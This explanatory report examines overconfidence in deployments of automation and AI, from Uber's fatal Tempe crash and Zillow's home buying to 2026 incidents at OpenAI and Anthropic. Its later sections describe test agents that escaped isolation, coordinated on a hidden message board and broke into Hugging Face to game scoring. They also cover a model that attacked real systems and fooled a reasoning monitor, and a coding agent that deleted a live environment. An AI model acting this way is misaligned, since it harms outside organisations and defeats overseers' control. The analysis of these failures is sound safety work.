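On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

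Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note the system's mistakes on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and cut the crew to one. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars.

Uber had also weakened the technical safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Uber's system waited a second before braking hard, because Uber worried about false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that second. If the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent a crash, the system only slowed the car gradually.

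The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for one second. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its own braking system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

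The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division's head of operations doubled as its safety manager, without experience in safety management, so nobody independent was checking the decisions to put more cars on the road. Uber rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

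Uber's leaders had little reason to overrate their self-driving car. Within a week of the fatal 2018 crash, the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, had emailed executives and lawyers that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles, Smart Cities Dive reports. Uber relied on the operator for safety. According to the NTSB, it assumed that an attentive person would see a hazard and react in time. If Uber's leaders were overconfident, it was mainly about how well people could supervise the car.

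The investigators' figures look more reassuring than Miller's. They counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller's figure implies about 14 damaged cars in February alone, but he may have included minor damage and cars that people were driving by hand.

Uber's fleet had also travelled the crash route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop. At the usual 95% confidence level, 560,000 miles without a death is compatible with a rate as high as one death every 187,000 miles, more than 400 times the rate for US drivers. Anyone at Uber who took comfort from that mileage would have been overprecise, though the investigators did not report that anyone did.

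Pressure to show progress explains these decisions about as well as overconfidence does. Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018). Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that the project's leaders may have dropped the second operator to log more miles. Some former workers suggested that the leaders wanted to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth demonstration ride because he might close the unit if the car braked erratically.

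Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a camera system that reported inattention immediately, a top speed of 25 miles an hour and Volvo's braking system switched on. It had removed the conflict with Volvo's radars by changing the frequency of its own.

### Waymo's slower removal of the driver

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had seen the problem with human monitors years earlier. Around 2013 Google let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways while the employees were supposed to watch the road. Cameras in the cars recorded people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told Reuters in October 2017 that the findings were "pretty scary". The company gave up on features that needed a person to take over suddenly and aimed for a car that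 would never need a human to take over.

Waymo then took years to remove the safety drivers from its cars. In late 2017 it began running some cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a suburb of Phoenix, at first with its own employees as passengers. It opened a paid service there in December 2018 but kept safety drivers in most of the cars. It opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. Waymo repeated the sequence in San Francisco, where it offered rides with a safety driver in 2021, driverless rides for employees in 2022 and driverless rides for anyone in June 2024.

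Waymo's leaders made bold public claims. Chief executive John Krafcik announced in November 2017 that fully self-driving cars had arrived. In March 2018 the company planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for perhaps a million trips a day. In April 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid trips a week, or roughly 36,000 a day. Waymo badly overestimated its growth but did not remove human drivers faster to catch up with its forecast.

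Krafcik also said, within a week of the Tempe crash, that he was confident Waymo's car would have coped with the same situation. He had some grounds for saying so, though it may sound like overplacement. The New York Times reported that Waymo's test cars in California averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions. Companies decide which interventions to report, and driving conditions differ between California and Arizona, but these factors can hardly account for a gap of several hundred times between Waymo and Uber.

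In a 2025 journal article, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver to estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. That distance is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.7 fatal crashes over it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Because the whole fleet runs the same software, cars everywhere will repeat a mistake like this until someone corrects it.

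Better judgment about human monitors is one explanation for the difference between the two companies, and money is another. Alphabet could pay for a decade of testing, while Uber was losing large sums, and Fortune wrote that many observers thought Uber's future depended on its self-driving programme.

### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. To make money, it had to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, later said the company had wanted to earn a margin on each sale without betting on the direction of the market. In February 2021 Zillow was confident enough in its predictions to start using its public online estimate as an opening cash offer on some houses.

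Zillow then sped up its purchases, from 3,805 houses in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third. The Wall Street Journal reported that year on an internal drive, Project Ketchup, to catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival. According to press accounts, managers restricted pricing analysts' ability to overrule the model and raised its offers so that more owners would accept.

In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new home purchases for the rest of the year and blamed a shortage of workers to repair the houses. Two weeks later it closed its home-buying business, wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, its chief executive, explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

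A company whose pricing model is right on average can still lose money in this business, through a version of the winner's curse. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that owners accept 80% of the high ones and 20% of the low ones. The company then overpays by an average of 3% on the houses it buys. Analysts who know the street can catch some of the high offers, so a rule that stops them from lowering a price removes a safeguard on the offers that owners are most likely to accept. Adding a fixed percentage to every offer increases both the average overpayment and the number of houses the company overpays for.

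Barton described something close to overprecision, but only after the loss, when it was more comfortable to blame unpredictable prices than a decision to bid higher. If the press accounts are right, Zillow paid more than its model recommended, so its managers can't simply have trusted the model too much. They may have extrapolated from the spring, when prices rose quickly and houses sold for more than Zillow had planned. They may also have thought that falling behind Opendoor was the bigger risk.

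Opendoor bought about 15,000 houses in the third quarter of 2021, the quarter whose losses led Zillow to close its home-buying business. At the end of that year, Opendoor seemed to have the better model. After mortgage rates rose, it lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022.

### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. The assistant was available in 23 countries within the month, but customers could still ask for a person.

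Klarna's estimate that its assistant did the work of 700 agents is lower than its other figures would suggest. The company also said that conversations took under two minutes, down from 11. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had needed 11 minutes of one person's undivided time, the assistant would have replaced about 2,600 agents working 160 hours a month. A figure of 700 implies about three minutes of agent time per conversation. Human agents may have handled several chats at once, or the assistant may have taken mostly short, easy questions. If it took mostly easy questions, the average satisfaction score would be weak evidence of how well it handles a disputed debt.

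By late 2024, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was saying that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier and that AI could already do every job that people do. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it reorganised customer service, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

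Klarna kept using its AI assistant after it began recruiting human agents, though many headlines treated the recruitment as the end of the experiment. The recruitment began as a small trial with remote workers, and the assistant continued to answer about two thirds of enquiries. When Klarna reported its third-quarter results in November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Its leaders had decided they needed more people alongside the AI, but their view of the AI apparently had not changed.

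Of the five companies, Klarna stated its belief most clearly, giving a number and a date before anything went wrong. But Siemiatkowski was preparing to take the company public, which he did in New York in September 2025, and a company that needs fewer staff is worth more to investors, so he had a reason to make these claims even if he privately expected less. He also corrected himself publicly within about 15 months, and the studies of forecasts give little reason to expect that from a very overconfident leader. Klarna has not published the quality data that would show how large the original mistake was.

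### Amazon's coding agent

Amazon released Kiro, an AI coding agent, in July 2025. That November it told its engineers to prefer Kiro to third-party tools and said it would not support additional ones, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week and were tracking whether they did.

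Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let the AI agent Kiro make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

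Amazon published an unusually sharp denial, attributing the interruption to "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls. It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that only one service had failed, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

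The two accounts differ more about blame than about events. Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro was involved. In both versions a person had overly broad access, and in the newspaper's version an agent used it. For a company deciding how to limit agents, that access is a failed safeguard whether or not the model made a mistake, much like the procurement agent's broad access in the six cyber agencies' example. Amazon has since added a safeguard that requires a second engineer to review access to live systems.

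A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from paying for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. Amazon answered in a post that only one incident involved AI in any way and that none involved AI-written code. In the one incident that did involve AI, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" in the post, which defines AI involvement narrowly. In the experiments on review, people also often acted on an AI's bad advice without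 checking it.

Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shopping site, wrote to staff that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. He also said Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. He wrote this after the incidents, so it shows that he knew then that the controls were incomplete, but not what he thought when engineers received the tools. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

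Commercial motives could explain the push for adoption even if executives judged the tool's reliability correctly. Amazon sells Kiro, and its use by thousands of Amazon engineers both advertises the product and provides feedback. Amazon has since changed the incentive, at least on paper. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's guidelines for engineers now stress results for customers over how much AI they use. Amazon's leadership remains enthusiastic. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that AWS head Matt Garman urged companies in November to be bold in deploying AI and argued that safety can't depend on an "emergency brake".

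### Judging a decision after the accident

Anyone who reads about the second operator in Uber's cars already knows that a woman died, which makes the risk look more obvious than it was. Psychologists call this error hindsight bias.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured hindsight bias using a decision much like Uber's. They asked people whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case debris caught on it and flooded the area. Among those who judged the choice in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. In a second group, who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city should have paid, although the researchers had told them to ignore hindsight.

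Evidence from before a failure should therefore get more weight. Miller wrote his email beforehand, and Uber had already caught 18 operators with their phones. The AWS employee called the outage "foreseeable" only after it happened, and Barton's account of what Zillow had anticipated also came afterward. Uber's return to two operators does not prove that one was too few, because a company would probably have gone back to two after a death even if the original decision had been reasonable.

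Good outcomes also distort judgment. In the spring of 2021, Zillow was making money with its automated pricing, and a critic who called it reckless would have seemed wrong. If the woman killed by an Uber test car in Tempe had crossed the road a minute later, people might have cited Uber's use of a single operator per car as an ordinary example of efficiency.

### Which cases become known

The public also hears about failures far more often than about uneventful deployments. Suppose that at 90 of 100 companies whose AI failed, the leaders had boasted about it beforehand. That would link boasting to failure only if fewer than 90 of every 100 successful companies had leaders who boasted, and hardly anyone collects the figure for successful companies. Krafcik's statements at Waymo suggest that it may be high.

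Choosing a success story has the same flaw. Until October 2023, General Motors' self-driving company Cruise looked much like Waymo. It too had begun with safety drivers, then tested without them, then carried paying passengers in San Francisco. That month one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. A few months before the crash, this comparison could have used Cruise as the careful company. Staged rollout still looks sensible because it limits how many people an early error can hurt, but one company's survival is weak evidence that it prevents failures.

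A company's fame also affects which failures become public. The December outage at Amazon became international news, although it affected only one minor service, because Amazon sells the tool involved. A manufacturer whose invoice agent paid a fake supplier would probably tell only its insurer. Well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often deployments go wrong and which kinds of error are common.

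### Beliefs on record and beliefs inferred

The Klarna and Waymo cases both record what leaders said before the results were known. Klarna's leaders made a claim about the AI to prospective investors. Waymo's account of its employees falling asleep is more useful because it links evidence to a belief and that belief to a decision about safeguards, although the company told the story itself, several years later. Waymo is also the case in which the leaders distrusted the arrangement they were testing.

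Zillow's leaders acted as if they expected prices to fall within a narrow range, and later said that their range had been narrow, but no public forecast from early 2021 includes a range. The evidence that Zillow restricted its analysts comes from press reports.

The Uber and Amazon cases only suggest what executives believed about the risks. Crash investigators reconstructed Uber's decisions in great detail and published its stated reasons, but they did not ask executives how likely they had thought a fatal crash was, which was outside their job of establishing causes and recommending changes. No public document gives any Amazon leader's advance estimate of what Kiro would do with access to live systems.

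## Case reports from the companies that build frontier AI

Amazon was already selling Kiro when its engineers let the agent change live systems. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable models) also run agents they have not finished testing. These companies should be the best judges of an agent's reliability, since they train the models and employ many of the people who study how models fail. They also have the strongest reasons to hurry, because their competition comes closest to a winner-take-all race.

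Testing a powerful model is risky because a developer has to switch off its safeguards to learn the most it could do in the wrong hands. The test environment is then the main barrier between the model and the outside world. In 2026 that barrier failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's staff expect from AI

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees largely the same questions in August 2026. The two groups gave similar accounts of what AI can do today but disagreed about how fast it will improve. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

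The employees may well be right. They see new models before anyone else, and 59% of them said AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But they also chose to join an AI company, and they gain if it succeeds.

Expecting AI to be powerful is different from expecting it to be reliable. Suppose a system solves a hard scientific problem once in 1,000 attempts, and researchers can check each answer. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An invoice agent that was right once in 1,000 attempts would be useless. A developer can therefore expect both great discoveries and frequent mistakes from the same model, and might want more safeguards for that reason. The survey's main findings are about abilities, time savings and jobs, so they don't show whether the staff overrate the reliability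 of agents.

### Agents inside Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing.

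*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic happen because an agent is waiting for a person. A manager could easily read that figure as a reason to cut approvals, since a log records the minutes an agent waits but not the mistakes the person prevented. The same imbalance made the doubling mandate at the software company look so successful.

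Anthropic slowed down in some areas before its incidents became known. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, after Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and monitored its internal coding agents. But the effort largely did not cover Anthropic's tests of its models, especially those in environments that other companies had built.

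### The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, some of them broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

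*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR carried out with Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that several of the company's assumptions failed. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. The test also contained tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for another way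 to pass, though a designer might expect them to simply fail.

OpenAI had also reserved its best safeguards for customers. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. Measuring a model's abilities is a good reason to switch off safeguards that block it, but it doesn't explain the lack of a monitor that only alerts a person, which would have left the measurement almost unchanged.

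The last assumption was that staff would recognise warning signs and pass them on. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

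The service crashed on July 4, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders closed the gaps they found, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents got round the repairs the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not realise that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

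OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose a needless pause costs $200,000 and a real breach costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%, so a responder who pauses only when a breach seems likely would let too many runs continue.

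The company also added separate layers of isolation and clearer rules about who can stop a run. It required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and on August 26 its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from that incident, and the next failure may look different, so this is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch it. Outside testers later found that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when the testers began their work, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs. This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's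 statement in August that it had monitored many such runs before the incident, unless the two accounts refer to different systems.

The outside investigation can't settle why staff let the run continue. Three people from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and its own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report flags. The investigation is good evidence about the agents, but only OpenAI has given an account of the staff's decisions.

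### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

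All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company knew, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems.

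Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. If one setup in 100 has an open connection, adding a separate check that catches nine in ten of those errors would reduce the rate to one in 1,000. That holds only if the check does not rest on the same misunderstanding as the setup.

Anthropic was also too sure of its first explanation. In July it wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised that judgment. Anthropic's researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually continued, stopping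 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and says the company should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own account.

In the July report, Anthropic also took some comfort from an unreleased research model that stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warned against reading much into this, but said it fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better. When researchers re-ran the model, it continued the attack in most runs, so the good outcome may have been luck.

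The September findings also bear on OpenAI's reliance on monitors that read a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50% of them. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions in real time, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

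Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules. Partners should check before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor runs live. They should also tell a model not to use the internet, instead of saying there is none.

### Choosing a version of Mythos 5

The September assessment contains a rare account of how a developer weighed safety against usefulness. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for one included early forms of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made a task impossible. Training for the other left them out, because staff had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped.

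In Anthropic's safety tests, the version without the exercises scored slightly worse, but the gap was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. In a later experiment, more exercises of this kind reduced the model's average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

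The staff could notice the difference in usability within days, but detecting a difference in rare harmful behaviour takes many tests. If one version misbehaves in 1% of runs and the other in 2%, a company needs about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. An inconclusive result from a smaller test is compatible with one version misbehaving twice as often as the other, and a company that finds it reassuring is being overprecise. Anthropic has not said that anyone made this mistake. Its staff may have understood the uncertainty and thought the gain in usability was worth the risk.

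### Shorter testing before release

Press reports since 2025 suggest that competition has shortened safety testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said the tests revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

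Google drew a related complaint that spring for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a model. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. The complaint was more about what Google published than how long it tested.

The number of days is a crude measure of testing, since automation can fit more tests into less time. Running the same tests for longer would also probably not have exposed the problem with Mythos 5, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

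Anthropic's own account of its training gives firmer evidence of development moving faster than checks. Anthropic writes that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had also dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents but hasn't shown that they did.

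### Overconfidence, rivalry, error and uncertainty

Anthropic's incidents involved an engineering error in which somebody left a connection open. But misconfigurations are common in software, and an executive who expects them pays for a second layer of protection. The model's behaviour was also part of the problem. In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

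Real uncertainty is a better excuse for resuming the tests. OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking systems without authorisation, and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. A well-calibrated leader might also have thought it unlikely. But by July 7, OpenAI's agents had got round their isolation in late May and late June, so resuming the tests made sense only if the repairs had closed the unknown gaps as well as the known ones. The company failed to pass on all the relevant facts it had to the people deciding, which can happen even if no individual is overconfident.

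If overconfidence played a part, it differed from that of a finance chief who trusts an invoice agent too much. OpenAI seems to have underestimated what its agents could do and been too sure of the controls meant to contain them. There is a hint of overplacement in Anthropic's July report, which listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that Anthropic's were closer to an operational failure and that its newest model had stopped by itself. Anthropic's own research undermined both claims within two months. Still, a public statement written in a week may not reflect what the company's leaders privately believed.

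Competition may have contributed to these incidents. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would keep its own protections stronger. Anthropic now supports a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that it sees slowing down alone as a disadvantage. Neither company blames competition when explaining its incidents, but companies have little reason to volunteer that.

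Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents, and OpenAI paused its largest-scale work for weeks, which suggests that they had misjudged the danger rather than knowingly accepted it. But the incidents also brought bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits, which gave the companies other reasons to pause, and a company loses less ground by pausing when a rival is pausing too. The pauses are therefore only weak evidence that the companies had misjudged the danger.

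### What the internal records would have to show

Records made before the incidents could separate these explanations better than interviews, which hindsight bias could distort.

| Question | Answer that suggests overconfidence | Answer that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| How likely did OpenAI's staff think another escape was when tests resumed on July 7? | Very unlikely, despite May and June | Likely, but a deadline mattered more; or nobody asked |
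| Why did on-call staff let the June 27 run continue? | They were sure the agents could do no harm | Most similar alerts had been false |
| Why did OpenAI's monitors not cover these tests? | Leaders thought isolation made them unnecessary | Monitoring would have cost too much or delayed a release |
| Why did Anthropic choose the more usable Mythos 5? | Staff took an inconclusive test as proof of safety | Staff saw the risk and accepted it to match a rival |

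If nobody asked how likely an escape was, leaders may have been too confident to ask, or too busy. The share of earlier alerts that were false alarms also matters, as does the cost of a breach. If 999 in 1,000 alerts are harmless, ignoring one is reasonable when a breach would cost little, but not when it would cost millions.

Outside investigators have so far concentrated on the models. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. The answers would reveal little about what executives expected. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which initially runs for eight weeks, lets employees share confidential information with the investigators, so METR could learn more about those expectations if it asked.

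Developers could check for overconfidence in the people who approve high-risk tests. Before each test, the approver could write down the chance that monitors would catch an escape by the AI system, and the company could compare that estimate with the results of staged attempts to get past the monitors.

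## Studies of boards, auditors and risk officers as checks

Someone who writes down what she expects from a risky AI test may still be the only person deciding whether it goes ahead. Most large companies already pay directors, auditors and risk officers to question such decisions. Researchers have measured how well some of them restrain overconfident leaders, but only in decisions about investment, acquisitions and bank risk, so applying the results to AI agents is an inference.

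### Boards after Sarbanes-Oxley

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, made executives certify their companies' accounts, and barred audit firms from selling many other services to their audit clients. New stock exchange rules required most of a board's directors to be independent. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, treated these reforms as a natural experiment and compared confident chief executives with others before and after 2002. They measured confidence by how far each executive's unexercised options were in the money.

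Their draft, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), uses about 22,000 company-years from 1992 to 2012. Before the reforms, companies with more confident chief executives spent more on capital projects than others in their industry. Afterwards that link was 74% weaker, or 63% weaker when Banerjee and colleagues compared each company only with itself over time.

Lower spending can mean a company gave up good projects, so the researchers also looked at company value. Before the reforms, a chief executive's confidence had no clear link to the company's market value relative to its assets. Afterwards, companies with more confident chief executives were higher on this measure. Their acquisitions also did better over the long run, although investors' first reactions to the deals did not change.

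The best evidence that the reforms caused these changes is that almost none of them were statistically significant among companies that already met the new requirements between 1998 and 2001. But the data needed to identify those companies covered only about 7,500 company-years, and a smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect.

Another weakness is that the reforms followed the collapse of the technology boom. Banerjee and colleagues controlled for changes that affected all companies equally, but confident chief executives may have been more common in the industries that suffered most. Some of the improvement in earnings may also be cosmetic, because accounting researchers have found that overconfident chief executives continued to manage their reported earnings after 2002.

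The study can't show which reform mattered, since audit committees, boards and certification changed at about the same time. It also found that executives' confidence was fairly stable from year to year, so the reforms probably restrained their actions without changing their beliefs.

### Small boards with an independent majority

A majority of independent directors may not be enough to check an overconfident chief executive. Kolasinski and Li (2013), in *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm’s Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they soon afterwards bought shares in their own company that then underperformed those of similar-sized companies. This measure identifies people who backed a mistaken belief with their own money, and it doesn't depend on unexercised options, which they may have just neglected to use.

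Kolasinski and Li's 2011 draft reports how much difference the board made at large US companies between 1996 and 2006. In the draft, a strong board is one with four to 12 members, most of them independent.

| Increase in the odds of an acquisition under an overconfident chief executive | Other boards | Strong boards |
|---|---|---|
| Any acquisition | 1.5 times | 1.11 times |
| Acquisition in a different industry | 2.24 times | 1.49 times |

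The difference between the boards was statistically significant for acquisitions in a different industry and just missed significance for acquisitions overall (p = 0.051). An independent majority on a board of any size had no significant effect.

Strong boards did not restrain chief executives whose share purchases later made money. Kolasinski and Li conclude that directors can distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence, though some of those gains may have been luck. They found that strong boards helped by reducing the number of deals, with no sign that the deals that went ahead were any better.

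*Why female board representation matters* (2018) found that male chief executives at companies with female directors were less likely to be overconfident, and that these companies made better acquisitions. Female directors might restrain chief executives, but overconfident chief executives might also prefer directors who resemble them.

### Learning from a personal loss

Kolasinski and Li also followed overconfident chief executives after they lost money on their share purchases. In the largest sample, these executives had about twice the usual odds of buying a company in a different industry before the loss. Afterward, their odds were lower than the average chief executive's, and their deals no longer did worse than average.

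The finance chiefs in the Duke survey learned much less from their wrong forecasts, possibly because a wrong survey answer costs them nothing, while a bad share purchase costs an executive her own money within months. A falling share price could also leave a company less able to buy other companies, but the analysis controls for recent share returns and cash holdings.

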